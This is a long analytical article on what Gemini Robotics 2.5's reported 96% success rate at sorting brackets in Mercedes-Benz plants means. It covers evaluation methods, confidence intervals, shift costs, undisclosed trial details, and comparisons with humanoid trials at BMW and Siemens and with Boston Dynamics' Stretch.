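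Tasks also differ in how much they really improve. In July, version 2 unscrewed light bulbs 92% of the time, so a new model could raise that rate by at most 9%. A task the old model always failed has far more room for improvement. Even with perfect measurements, the largest gain would be a poor guide to a typical task. The median gain, which half the tasks exceed, would be a better one, but the published accounts don't include it.

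### How to compare two robot models

A fair comparison requires a written definition of success before the trials begin. For folding trousers, it might require the robot to finish within two minutes, without help, and leave the two legs lined up to within 3 cm. If the team chooses the definition after watching the robots, it may be tempted to accept a crooked fold because the robot came close. The definition should also cover trials in which a person stops the robot to prevent damage, which would normally count as failures.

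Both models should be trained on the same amount of data for the tasks. On the Dexmate robot, On-Device 2 succeeded 24.4% of the time with the least training data in the comparison, while the older On-Device 1 succeeded 33.3% of the time with the most. A team that gave On-Device 1 more data could have concluded that it was the better model. The robots, hands and cameras should also be the same, unless the purpose is to compare complete systems.

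The team should then alternate between the two models, as DeepMind alternated between settings when it measured the effect of thinking in version 1.5, and use the same starting positions for both. Objects change during testing. For example, a ribbon creases after the robot has tied it a few times. A person can restore a starting position by arranging the objects until the live camera image matches a saved one.

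Matched starting positions also allow the models to be compared position by position. In the example of 4 and 8 successes, the new model might have succeeded at all four positions where the old one did and at four others. Only those other four positions would distinguish the models. If both were equally good, the chance that the same model would do better at all four is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. This is slightly stronger evidence than the 17% from the unmatched test, but getting below 5% would take six such positions, with the same model doing better at all of them.

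People who score the attempts shouldn't know which model was running. Many cases are close, such as a bow that is loose but still holds, and someone who hopes the new model will win may score it more generously. The scorers can watch recordings in random order, with nothing on screen to identify the model. Hiding the model from the person who resets the objects is just as important, because they might otherwise spread the trousers out a little more neatly for one model than for another. A computer can choose the model and hide the choice until scoring is finished.

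A robot that makes both loops of a bow but never pulls them tight has a success rate of zero, the same as a robot that can't pick up the ribbon. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* measured such differences with a progress score, which gives credit for completing part of a task. This helps engineers see where a robot gets stuck, but customers need the whole task done. If a company mixes the two measures, a 60% score could mean that the robot finished 60% of its attempts or got 60% of the way through every one.

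Finally, the team should publish the result for every task, including those on which the new model did worse. An average can hide complete failures, as it did for a network tested on HumanoidArena. DeepMind could also repeat the light-bulb and bag tests from July, so that anyone could compare version 2.5 with the rates already published for version 2.

### How laboratory scores can mislead

A robot usually does better with objects and surroundings like those in its training data. The results for version 1.5 give an idea of how much this matters. DeepMind tested it on familiar tasks and on four kinds of change, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives these progress scores, where 1 means that the robot always finished the task:

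| Kind of test | Example of the change | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | None | 0.83 |
| New appearance | Different background or lighting | 0.81 |
| New instruction | The same request in other words | 0.76 |
| New task | A job the robot has not practised | 0.70 |
| New movement | An object of an unfamiliar shape | 0.54 |

Changes in appearance had almost no effect on the score, but the need for new movements lowered it by more than a third. The model evidently finds it much easier to recognise an unfamiliar mug than to work out how to grip it. An evaluation with familiar objects could therefore give a much higher score than one with new objects, even if the tasks had the same names. The July model card lists tasks unlike those in the training data as a weakness of On-Device 2, so at least that smaller model still had the problem.

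Engineers also tend to remove difficulties from a laboratory without meaning to. They choose lamps that don't cause glare, fix the cameras in place, put objects within easy reach and learn which tablecloth makes a white ribbon easy to see. A model that depends on these conditions will do worse in a room that nobody has prepared.

The developer's choice of tasks also affects the results, because a company naturally tests the abilities it has been working on. If its engineers run the same tests every week and keep whichever version of the model scores best, they gradually fit the model to those tests, and some of the improvement will disappear on tasks they have never tried. The simplest protection is to set some tasks aside until development is finished, or to let someone else choose the tasks.

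The size of DeepMind's evaluation reduces some of these risks. It would be hard to tune a model to 200 different tasks, and an average over so many is more convincing than a handful of good videos. But the tasks may overlap heavily. Picking up 20 kinds of pastry could count as 20 tasks or as one, and the published accounts don't explain how DeepMind counted.

### Tests from outside DeepMind

In an independent benchmark, someone other than the developer chooses the tasks and scoring rules, and any team with access to a model can run the same test. *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents one for long robot tasks. It contains 410 simulated task environments, though some pair the same task with different robots. Most of the designers are from universities, but some work at Sharpa, whose robotic hands are used in the benchmark and on Apollo 2.

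The benchmark tests general AI models that plan a task and write code to control the robot. A model receives a description of the task, camera images and the robot's joint positions. After its code moves the robot, the model receives new observations and can change its plan. This makes the benchmark better suited to a planner such as ER 2 than to a controller such as Gemini Robotics 2.5.

Many of the tasks are puzzles in which an early mistake causes trouble later. In the Tower of Hanoi, the robot moves rings between pegs without placing a larger ring on a smaller one. The shortest solutions range from 1 to 31 moves, and the team also varies the weight of the rings, the friction and how tightly the rings fit the pegs. Other tasks include taking apart a wooden puzzle of six interlocking pieces, solving a Rubik's cube and tidying a bookshelf. In one group of tasks, the robot has to hit targets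 with a limited number of projectiles, sometimes by knocking over a row of dominoes.

Separate software determines whether an attempt succeeded. It checks the final result, whether the robot followed the rules throughout, and whether its movements were physically valid. Reaching the right arrangement through an illegal move therefore does not count as a success. Some tasks also require the robot to let go of the object and leave it stable.

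Running all 410 environments would be expensive, so Chen, Zhou and colleagues selected 100, each with four fixed starting conditions. They split these into an easy half and a hard half based on features of the tasks, such as the number of moves, because a split based on the models' scores would have shifted whenever a better model appeared.

The team's selection is biased towards tasks that most models can attempt. It includes relatively few tasks with five-fingered hands, and those are among the easier ones, so a high score on the benchmark would be weak evidence of skill with a hand such as the SharpaWave. For the projectile tasks, the team chose only from the 80 scenes, out of 100, that had already been completed. This ensures that every chosen scene is possible, but it leaves out scenes that may have been too hard.

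Chen, Zhou and colleagues used the benchmark to compare OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and they illustrate both successful and failed runs. One of their measures, Pass@2, counts a condition as solved if either of two attempts succeeds, so it gives higher scores than an ordinary success rate. A model that succeeds half the time would score 75% if the two attempts were independent. Any comparison with DeepMind's percentages would have to allow for the extra attempt.

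Simulation gives every model the same starting conditions, which is hard to achieve with real cloth or ribbon, but it is less reliable for the flexible objects in DeepMind's set. Some outside groups test on physical robots instead. Chen, Zhou and colleagues mention two examples, Words to World and an early version of AA-Robotics. A similar test of Gemini Robotics 2.5 would need DeepMind's cooperation, because only Google's robotics partners can run the model.

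## The trials in the Mercedes-Benz plants

The Apollo 2 robots worked on active production lines in Kecskemét and Sindelfingen, where they picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and placed them in trays in assembly order. DeepMind reports a 96% success rate and describes the trial as a proof of concept.

### Why car plants need kitting

Brackets hold parts such as pipes, cables and control units to the body of a car. Their shape often depends on the model, the engine and which side the steering wheel is on. Many assembly lines build different versions of a car one after another, so a worker may need a different bracket every minute or so.

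If a bracket came in eight versions, each in a bin 1.2 metres wide, the bins would take up almost 10 metres of the line when placed side by side. Fetching a bracket from 5 metres away would take a worker about eight seconds at walking pace, and someone in a hurry could easily take the wrong version.

Kitting moves this work away from the line. Someone in a separate area fills a tray with the brackets for the next cars, and the worker on the line takes the next bracket each time. According to Abel (2026), in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the trial used the order that the cars moving down the line require. Some engineers call this sequencing and use "kitting" only for collecting all the different parts that one car needs.

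A person usually still has to fill the trays. People can learn to recognise a new bracket in minutes, and they can feel when two are stuck together. A conventional robot arm with a 3D camera can also pick loose parts from a bin, but engineers may have to adjust the software and the gripper for each new part. The supplier could instead pack every bracket in its own slot so that a simple arm can find it, but the extra packaging and lorry space make this more expensive than shipping loose parts in a bin.

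### What makes the brackets hard to pick

Brackets have holes, hooks and bent edges that catch on each other. When a robot lifts one, a second may come up with it. The robot then has to shake the extra bracket loose or put both back. If it doesn't detect the extra bracket, that bracket may fall on the floor or into the wrong slot.

Shiny metal makes camera images harder to interpret. A bright reflection can hide the edge of a bracket or look like an edge, and it moves whenever the robot's head moves. Many depth cameras project a pattern of light and calculate distances from where the pattern lands. Polished metal reflects some of that light away from the camera, which leaves gaps in the depth image.

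The job also gets harder as the bin empties. In a full bin, some brackets lie loose on top. The last few may lie flat on the bottom or against a wall, where fingers can't easily get underneath them, and the arm may block the robot's view when it reaches that far down. A trial that used only full bins would be easier than a normal shift.

Brackets for the left and right sides of a car are often mirror images, and other versions may differ by a single hole. If each bin holds one version, the robot only has to reach into the correct bin, but if a bin holds several, the robot has to tell them apart at any angle, even when other brackets partly cover them. Abel writes that the bins were filled at random, which could mean that they held a mix of versions or only that the brackets lay in random positions.

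Finally, one mistake in the order can put most of a tray's brackets in the wrong slots. If a robot filling 12 slots drops the third bracket without noticing and puts the fourth in the third slot, then continues in order, nine slots will contain the bracket for the following car and the last will be empty. A robot that keeps track of the slot for each bracket would leave only the third slot empty.

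### From carrying kits to filling them

Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik first considered a different job for the robots. In March 2024, they agreed to look for suitable uses for humanoids in the carmaker's plants. RoboticsTomorrow (2024) reported that Mercedes-Benz might have Apollo bring assembly kits to workers on the line and inspect the parts at the same time. According to India Seatrade News' *Mercedes-Benz looks at logistics uses for Apollo humanoid robots*, Apptronik also planned to have the robots deliver boxes of kitted parts at a later stage of production. Jörg Burzer, then the carmaker's head of production, spoke of using robots to fill labour gaps, including in low-skilled work.

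A robot that delivers kits mainly has to walk and carry boxes, which can all be the same size and have the same handles. Filling a kit takes much more dexterity, but the robot can stay in one place.

According to heise online's *Humanoid robots*, Mercedes-Benz tested Apollo in Berlin and Kecskemét for about a year before it decided to invest in Apptronik. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, reports in *Apptronik Apollo targets repetitive warehousing* that in Berlin the robot moved components to the line and did initial quality checks, and that production staff taught it by teleoperation. These trials probably used the first version of Apollo. Further trials took place in Kecskemét and Sindelfingen in 2026.

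Kitting brackets is a good first factory job for Gemini Robotics 2.5 because the robot repeats similar movements many times, which gives engineers plenty of attempts to learn from. A bracket usually survives a fall, and a person can check a tray before it reaches the line. The task also suits the models' strengths, since version 2 did fairly well at kitting with various tools in July, with a result of 78.9%. That test used a Franka Duo with grippers, so the increase to 96% does not measure the improvement between versions.

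### Preparing the robots

Apptronik was collecting training data at Mercedes-Benz by June 2026, according to Robotics 24/7's *Apptronik unveils Apollo 2 humanoid robot, opens Robot Park*. For the bracket task, an operator could record both ordinary picks and awkward ones, such as separating two brackets or lifting one from a corner.

Some of the preparation may have taken place in simulation. Abel reports that Gemini 4 Argon generated thousands of simulated trials for version 2.5, but doesn't say whether any of them involved brackets.

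The companies then post-trained the model for the task. 宋 reports that Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said performance improved markedly after just a few weeks of this training. Cardenas gave no success rate from before or after it.

A few weeks is enough to collect far more data than the two hours per task in the CLIFT study. One robot recording six hours a day, five days a week, would produce 90 hours of data in three weeks. A fleet could match that in a few days, so the effort required for the preparation depends heavily on how many robots and operators took part.

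The benefit to Mercedes-Benz also depends on how much of this work a new bracket would require. The plant can spread the cost over many parts if the robot can handle a slightly different shape straight away. But if each new shape takes another few weeks, the humanoid loses much of its advantage over a conventional arm that engineers have to set up again for each one.

### Filling a tray

The companies haven't described each step of the work in the plants, but the robots probably filled a tray with DeepMind's usual split between a planner and a controller.

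The planner first needs the order of the cars, which the plant's production software already has and could send as text. If the next three cars need a left bracket, a right bracket and another left one, the planner can start with an instruction such as "put a left bracket in the first slot".

The controller then has to choose a bracket that the hand can reach, grip it, pull it free and turn it to fit the slot. The planner then checks the tray. If the first slot is still empty, the planner can repeat the instruction. Otherwise, it moves on to the right bracket for the second slot.

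The order is easy to change because it is kept in the planner, which can send different instructions without anyone retraining the controller. But the planner has to check each bracket's type as well as its position, because a full tray can look correct even if two similar brackets are in each other's places.

The 96% is a combined result for the two models, so it reflects the planner's ordering mistakes as well as failed grasps, if DeepMind counted both as failures. It doesn't show which model caused most of the errors, so engineers outside the project can't tell whether the robots need better hands, movements or checking.

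### Moving from the laboratory to the line

Cardenas also said that performance dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real Mercedes-Benz production line, according to 宋. A factory is less predictable than a laboratory. Sunlight may reach the bin at certain times of day, a new batch of brackets may be oily, and people and vehicles pass in the background.

The small drop fits the laboratory results for Gemini Robotics 1.5, which performed much better in new surroundings than on new movements. If the robots trained on the same brackets and bins that they later used in the plants, the move would mostly have changed the camera images. Using new brackets as well would have made the test much harder.

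Cardenas's statement would be more informative with a laboratory success rate for comparison. If the 96% comes from the production lines and both tests used the same criterion, the drop was at most four percentage points, because the laboratory rate can't have been above 100%. But even a fall from 98% to 96% would double the failures, from two in every hundred attempts to four, and a fall from 99% would quadruple them.

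If some of the training data came from the same production lines, it already included their lighting and surroundings. Training on those lines would be a sensible way to prepare the robots for work there, but it would make the small drop weaker evidence that they could move to an unfamiliar plant.

### What the companies have not disclosed

凤凰网 and 宋 both note that DeepMind left out the duration, the number of attempts and the pace of the line. Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026) adds that Google didn't disclose how many parts the robots sorted or how often people had to help. Several other basic facts are also missing from the published accounts:

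| Undisclosed fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 24 successes in 25 attempts and 9,600 in 10,000 both give 96% |
| Duration | A few hours would reveal little about wear, breakdowns or new batches of parts |
| Cycle time | A reliable robot may still be too slow to supply the line |
| Definition of success | An attempt could be one bracket or a whole tray, and a second try might be allowed |
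| Interventions | A person may have separated tangled brackets or restarted a robot |
| Number of robots | One robot per plant would show less about differences between machines than a fleet |
| Results for each plant | One plant may have done much better than the other |
| Number of bracket versions | Telling two versions apart is easier than telling 20 apart |
| Use of the parts | The brackets may have gone into cars or back into the bins |

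宋 describes the robots as working autonomously, so an operator presumably didn't steer them through ordinary picks, but someone could still have taken over when a robot got stuck. Sacra points out that teleoperation can deal with unusual cases in factories and warehouses while producing more training data. A company could run robots profitably this way, but the cost would depend on how many robots one operator could look after.

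It is also unclear whether workers building cars used the trays the robots filled. The robots worked on active production lines, but Mercedes-Benz could have had a person check every tray before it was used, or had people fill the real trays while the robots filled duplicates. Either would be a reasonable precaution in a first trial. If the plant relied directly on the robots' trays, the trial would be stronger evidence that the robots could fit into production.

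It is also unclear which hands the factory robots used. Gasgoo mentions "dexterous hands", and Monitor says Apollo 2 has SharpaWave hands, but Apollo 2 has also worked with simpler ones. If the factory robots used SharpaWave hands, 96% would be far above most of version 2's July results with them. Much of the difference could come from the task, though, since a rigid bracket is easier to handle than a plastic bag.

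Coverage since the release has added little to the result. Monitor noted two days after the release that Google had published no comparison with people. Abel wrote two weeks after it that human workers do the task almost without error, but gave no measured error rate for them and no new figures for the robots. Neither includes a statement from Mercedes-Benz about the trial. Cardenas's comments are the main public statement from the companies that worked with DeepMind.

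### What each company stands to gain

Google has two interests in the trial. It supplies the AI models, and a good result in a car plant may attract other robot makers to those models. It also owns shares in Apptronik. Sacra reports that Google led the $350 million first closing of Apptronik's funding round in February 2025, and that Mercedes-Benz joined when the round grew the following month.

Mercedes-Benz planned to invest a sum in the low tens of millions in Apptronik, according to heise online. Its share of the company was probably small. Sacra cites a valuation of about $5.3 billion after Apptronik's February 2026 funding, roughly three times the earlier valuation. At the earlier valuation of about $1.8 billion, $20 million would have bought about 1% of the company. Mercedes-Benz invested again in 2026, in the $520 million extension that Apptronik (2026) announced that February.

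Mercedes-Benz has more to gain from robots that work well in its plants than from a rise in the value of such a small stake. It also has good reason to measure their performance carefully, because it would bear much of the cost if it bought robots based on a misleading success rate. But the published 96% comes from DeepMind, and outsiders can't tell whether Mercedes-Benz counted the successes itself or uses a stricter standard internally.

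Six days after the release of Gemini Robotics 2.5, Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reported that Apptronik had expanded its partnership with the logistics company GXO. The companies plan to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo robots in warehouses over four years. GXO would use them under a "robots as a service" model, in which a customer typically pays to use the robots instead of buying them.

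A good result at Mercedes-Benz helps Apptronik persuade companies like GXO that its robots can do useful work. But GXO has made its rollout of 1,000 warehouse robots conditional on successful trials, so the 96% from the car plants won't be enough on its own.

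## What a 96% success rate means on a production line

A robot with a 96% success rate fails about once in every 25 attempts. Whether a plant can use such a robot depends on what counts as an attempt, how many attempts the robot makes in a shift and what happens after each failure. DeepMind hasn't disclosed these details of the Mercedes-Benz trial, but calculations with assumed numbers show how much each one matters.

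### How precise the figure is

A measured success rate is only an estimate. A robot with a true success rate of 93% will sometimes succeed in 96 out of 100 attempts by chance.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. For success rates close to 100%, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. If a robot succeeds in a fraction *m* of *n* attempts, the 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate *p* that is within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) of *m*. The square root is the typical error due to chance, and the error exceeds 1.96 times that size only about 5% of the time.

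A simpler textbook formula puts the measured rate inside the square root instead of the true one. For 48 successes in 50 attempts, it gives a range of 91% to 101%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval always stays within that limit.

| Attempts | Successes | 95% Wilson interval | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 87% to 99% | 11 to 135 |
| 100 | 96 | 90% to 98% | 16 to 98 |
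| 1,000 | 960 | 95% to 97% | 30 to 54 |
| 10,000 | 9,600 | 95.6% to 96.4% | 36 to 44 |

If the 96% comes from 50 attempts, the robots' true failure rate might be anywhere from one in 90 to one in seven. That range is too wide for a plant to plan its staffing, but 1,000 attempts would narrow it enough to be useful.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but failures in a factory often come in groups. An oily batch of brackets might cause several in a row. If 40 failures in 1,000 attempts came from ten episodes of four failures each, the result would be about as informative as 250 independent attempts, and the interval would widen to 93–98%.

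The interval also accounts only for chance variation. If the robots always picked from full bins, for example, more attempts would give a more precise success rate for full bins but wouldn't show how often the robots succeed with nearly empty ones.

### Brackets or whole trays

The 96% could refer to single brackets or to complete trays. If it refers to single brackets, and a tray holds ten, the chance that all ten are right is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, so about one tray in three would contain at least one mistake.

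If 96% of ten-bracket trays were completely correct, the robots would be getting each bracket right about 99.6% of the time, or making about one error in every 245 brackets. The published figure could therefore describe this error rate or one about ten times higher, depending on whether it counts trays or individual brackets.

The 96% figure could also refer to single grasps, with retries allowed. A robot that misses a bracket, detects the miss and picks the bracket up on the second try has failed one grasp but still filled the slot. If every failed grasp got one retry with the same 96% chance of success, 99.8% of brackets would be placed, and 98% of ten-bracket trays would be correct. This is the most favourable reading, because it assumes that the planner detects every failure.

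### An eight-hour shift

Suppose a robot picks 120 brackets an hour. In an eight-hour shift it makes 960 picks, and at a 4% failure rate, about 38 of them fail. If a person takes two minutes to fix each failure, the robot needs about 77 minutes of help per shift, with an interruption every 12 or 13 minutes on average.

| Success rate per bracket | Ten-bracket trays with no mistakes | Failures in 960 picks | Help at two minutes each |
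|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 38 | 77 minutes |
| 99% | 90% | 10 | 19 minutes |
| 99.6% | 96% | 4 | 8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1 | 2 minutes |

If the robot has to stop while it waits for help, each pick takes an average of 34.8 seconds, including the time lost to failures. The robot then makes about 828 picks instead of 960, losing about 14% of its output, with 33 failures and 66 minutes of help.

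The plant should compare the time people spend helping the robot with the time it saves them. If a person could pick a bracket in 10 seconds, 960 brackets would take 160 minutes. A robot that needs 77 minutes of help would save only about half of that labour, because each rescue takes as long as picking 12 brackets by hand. Shortening the rescues would help as much as reducing failures by the same proportion. If the person only had to press a button to make the robot try again, each rescue might take 10 seconds instead of two minutes.

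Interruptions also use up more of a worker's time than the minutes they last, because someone who has to walk over to a robot every 12 minutes can't easily do another job in between. One person could look after several robots instead, but two will sometimes fail at once, and one will have to wait.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

If a robot drops a bracket and calls for help, the plant loses a few minutes. If it puts the wrong bracket in the tray without detecting the error, that bracket goes to the assembly line. A worker may find that it doesn't fit and have to fetch another one while the car moves on. Worse, the bracket may fit well enough for the worker to install it, and the plant discovers the error only when someone tries to attach a pipe to the bracket.

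If the robot in the example detects 90% of its 38 failures, about four per shift reach the line. Suppose each of those holds up 50 workers for one minute. The plant then loses about 190 minutes of paid work, nearly three times the 69 minutes workers spend helping with the failures the robot did detect. A plant manager might therefore prefer a robot that fails more often but nearly always detects its failures.

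A separate check can catch mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. For example, a fixed camera above the tray could compare each bracket with the order from the production software. If it caught 95% of the remaining errors, only about one would reach the line every five shifts. But if the camera also rejected 1% of the correct brackets, it would add about nine interruptions per shift.

A mistake in kitting doesn't have to stop the line straight away, because a kitting area can keep a stock of filled trays. If the line uses 120 brackets an hour, ten full trays of ten brackets last 50 minutes, long enough for someone to deal with most failures. O'Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, argues that a dropped bracket halts the station and backs up the entire line, which would be true if the robot handed each bracket directly to the line. A stock of trays doesn't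 help when one of them contains a wrong bracket.

### What a plant needs to know before buying

A production manager would need at least five measurements in addition to a success rate:

- Cycle time, from the start of one pick or tray to the start of the next. The average has to keep up with the line, and the slowest cycles determine how many spare trays the plant needs.
- Interventions per shift, including remote ones. A company that counts only visits by people in the plant could leave out every time an operator took over from another building.
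- Undetected errors, counted by someone who checks the filled trays against the order. The robot's own records can't supply this number.
- Uptime, the share of the scheduled time in which the robot can work. It should take account of battery changes, software restarts and repairs.
- Cost per correct kit, including the robot, its maintenance and the wages of the people who help it.

An example with assumed prices shows how much reliability affects the cost. Apollo 2's unverified price of $85,000 comes to about $7 an hour over 12,000 hours, or three years of two shifts a day. The example also assumes $5 an hour for maintenance, software and electricity, and $40 an hour for the person who helps the robot.

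At a 96% success rate, the robot fills about 83 ten-bracket trays in a shift. Running it costs $96 and help costs another $44, or about $1.69 per tray. At 99.6%, it fills about 94 trays and needs only $5 of help, so the cost falls to $1.07 per tray. A person who picked a bracket every 10 seconds would fill 36 trays an hour at $1.11 each. With these numbers, at 96% the humanoid is more expensive than a person, and at 99.6% it is slightly cheaper. A faster robot or a lower wage would change the comparison, and the calculation leaves out the cost of training the robot and of any mistakes that reach the line.

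### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, has published more about its work in a car plant than DeepMind has. In 2025, its Figure 02 robots loaded sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In each cycle, the robot took three parts from racks or bins and placed them within 5 mm of their target positions. Conventional robot arms then welded them.

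Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* defines three of the measures a plant needs:

- The whole cycle could take no more than 84 seconds, with 37 seconds for loading.
- The robot had to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift.
- The number of times a person had to pause or reset the robot was to be zero per shift.

These are targets, as heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* also makes clear. Figure AI doesn't give the accuracy the robots achieved or the number of interventions, but its reference to "every intervention logged" suggests that people had to step in at least sometimes.

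The accuracy target is stricter than it looks, because one misplaced part spoils the whole cycle. To load three parts correctly 99% of the time, the robot must place each one correctly about 99.7% of the time. A robot that placed each part correctly 96% of the time would complete only 88% of cycles. But BMW's parts may have been easier to pick than loose brackets, so the comparison is more useful for understanding what a car plant requires than for judging which robot is better.

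Figure AI also reported that the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours. That is about 72 parts an hour or, at three parts per cycle, 24 cycles an hour, one every 150 seconds. At one cycle every 84 seconds, they would have completed about 43 cycles an hour. The 1,250 hours may include tests, breaks in production and time spent waiting for the welding robots, so the difference doesn't prove that the robots were too slow. But because the two rates can differ this much, a plant needs to know both the time for a single cycle and the output over a whole shift.

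Months of work also revealed faults that a short trial could have missed. Figure AI ran its robots in 10-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and found that the forearm was the part most likely to fail. The forearm had to fit three degrees of freedom into a small space and cope with heat. For its next robot, Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist and connected the motor controllers directly to the main computer.

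BMW's later decisions are some evidence that the trial was useful. BMW Group said the Spartanburg results demonstrated "measurable added value under real-world conditions". In June 2026, Figure 03 took over parts sequencing in the plant's logistics area, according to *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (Boeriu, 2026). That job is close to the one Apollo 2 did for Mercedes-Benz, so accuracy and intervention figures from Spartanburg would be especially useful for comparison.

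BMW is also testing AEON, a wheeled humanoid robot made by the technology company Hexagon, at its Leipzig plant. The pilot phase covers battery assembly and component manufacturing, according to dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026).

### Carrying containers at Siemens

Siemens tested HMND 01 Alpha, a wheeled humanoid robot made by the British company Humanoid, at the Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot picked up totes, which are reusable plastic containers, and carried them to where people needed them. Siemens (2026) reported that the robot moved 60 totes an hour, had an uptime of more than eight hours and succeeded in more than 90% of its autonomous attempts to pick up and place a tote.

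Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid, Siemens complete proof of concept to test humanoid robots* adds that the factory trial lasted two weeks and used totes of two sizes. The robot also had to work autonomously for more than 30 minutes without a break. Because that requirement is much shorter than the eight hours of uptime, the uptime figure doesn't show that the robot worked a whole shift without help.

The companies measured two success rates, one overall and one for autonomous work, and both were above 90%. The overall rate probably includes attempts that a person helped to complete. Publishing the two separately is good practice, because the gap would show how much the result depended on people. But we can't tell how big the gap was from "above 90%", since the rates could have been 91% and 99%, or almost the same.

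At 60 moves an hour, a 90% success rate would mean six failures an hour, or 48 in an eight-hour shift. The chance of completing 30 moves in a row without a failure would be about 4% (0.9³⁰). The robot's true success rate may therefore have been well above 90%, or it may have recovered from some failures by itself during the half-hour runs.

Apollo 2's 96% success rate is higher than the threshold in Erlangen, and picking tangled brackets should be harder than lifting containers of known sizes. But the Erlangen figure is more useful to someone planning a production line, because Siemens disclosed the pace and Robotics 24/7 reported the length of the trial.

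### Stretch and the case for specialised machines

Boston Dynamics' Stretch is a warehouse robot built mainly to unload boxes from trailers and shipping containers. It has a wheeled base and a single large arm with a suction gripper, which suits flat cardboard. By December 2026, Stretch robots had unloaded more than 50 million boxes, according to *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). The fleet now unloads about 800,000 a week for customers including DHL, Gap and Maersk.

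Robotics & Automation News gives no success rate or number of interventions for Stretch either. But Stretch's workload is some evidence of its reliability, since companies are unlikely to keep using a robot at many sites if helping it takes more work than unloading the boxes by hand. If 4% of 800,000 boxes needed two minutes of help each, people would spend more than 1,000 hours a week helping the robots.

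| Robot and job | Published workload | Published pace | Success rate | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, kitting brackets | None | None | 96% | Not published |
| Figure 02, loading metal parts | 90,000+ parts in 1,250+ hours | Required cycle of 84 seconds | Target above 99% per shift | Target of zero per shift |
| HMND 01 Alpha, moving totes | Two weeks on site | 60 moves an hour | Above 90% | Not published |
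| Stretch, unloading boxes | 50 million+ boxes | About 800,000 a week for the fleet | Not published | Not published |

O'Shei mainly argues that a production manager cares about one station. DeepMind presents Gemini Robotics 2.5 as a model with hundreds of skills, but a plant that needs brackets sorted has no use for the ability to fold laundry. O'Shei thinks such a plant needs a robot to run thousands of consecutive cycles without an unhandled error or a manual reset.

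A robot that fails once in 25 picks is far below this standard if a person has to fix each failure. Its chance of completing 100 picks in a row without a failure would be less than 2% (0.96¹⁰⁰). To have a 50% chance of completing 1,000 in a row, it would need a success rate of 99.93%. The standard allows failures that the robot corrects itself, so an Apollo 2 that dropped a bracket and picked it up again would still pass.

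Engineers designing a machine for one job can choose a gripper that fits the bracket, put cameras and lights where they work best, and leave out legs, a head and any joints the job doesn't need. Fewer parts usually mean fewer breakdowns. The machine can also be faster because it doesn't have to move like a person.

### The value of learning the next task

DeepMind and Apptronik want the same robot and AI model to learn many jobs beyond sorting one kind of bracket. Cardenas's account of rapid improvement after a few weeks of post-training supports this aim. If they succeed, a plant that builds a new car model could record new demonstrations instead of ordering a new machine.

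The choice between a specialised machine and a humanoid depends on how often the work changes. Suppose redesigning a specialised machine for a new job costs $60,000 and training a humanoid for it costs $15,000, so the humanoid saves the plant $45,000 per change. The humanoid in the earlier example needs $44 of help per shift, or $22,000 a year with 500 shifts. If the specialised machine needs almost no help and the two otherwise cost the same, the humanoid is cheaper when the job changes more often than about once every two years. If the humanoid also needed new hands or months of practice for each change, the job would have to change even more often for the humanoid to be cheaper.

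A general robot could also do several small jobs in one day. Sorting one type of bracket might take only two hours, too little to justify a dedicated machine. A humanoid that worked two hours at each of four stations could spread its cost over all of them. But it would need to be reliable at every station, and someone would have to keep it working at each one as parts and containers changed.

The Mercedes-Benz trial doesn't test this advantage, because the robots did only one job. A better test would be to give the same robots a second kitting task with different parts, and publish how long they took to reach the same success rate and whether they could still do the first task as well as before.

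### Closing the last 4%

Rao has described closing the last 4% as a "steep road", according to a November 2026 report by Ars Technica. One reason is that failures become harder to find as a robot improves. At a 96% success rate, a robot making 120 picks an hour produces 100 failures for engineers to study in about 21 hours. At 99.9%, it takes more than 800 hours to produce as many. Engineers also tend to eliminate the common failures with a single cause first, such as a gripper that closes too early. The rest may have dozens of causes, each appearing only a few times in the data.

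Proving the improvement also takes longer. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 100 picks, a team needs about 300 successes in a row. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 in a row, which takes 25 hours at 120 picks an hour. If the robot fails even once, the team needs more attempts.

A fleet of ten robots doing the same job would produce 100 failures in about 83 hours instead of 833, and all ten could use the improved model. Companies can also make the job easier instead of improving the model. A shallower bin would keep brackets within reach, and a tray with slots of different shapes would stop the robot from inserting the wrong version. These changes are ordinary factory engineering, but each gives up some of the flexibility a general robot is supposed to provide.

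### GXO's plan for up to 1,000 robots

GXO's rollout of Apollo robots depends on trials that will begin in working warehouses in 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News. The robots will pick goods, move cases and totes, pack orders and sort items. The companies will assess each one of these uses against agreed measures of productivity, safety and operations, then decide from the results which uses to introduce first.

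If the trials succeed, the first deployment will follow in North America in late 2027. The 1,000 robots are an upper limit, not an order.

How much help the robots need would matter far more at that scale. If each robot needed 66 minutes of help per shift, as in the kitting example, 1,000 robots would keep about 138 people busy full time. With a tenth as many failures, the robots would need about 16 people. Warehouse work could be harder than sorting brackets because the goods vary more and change more often.

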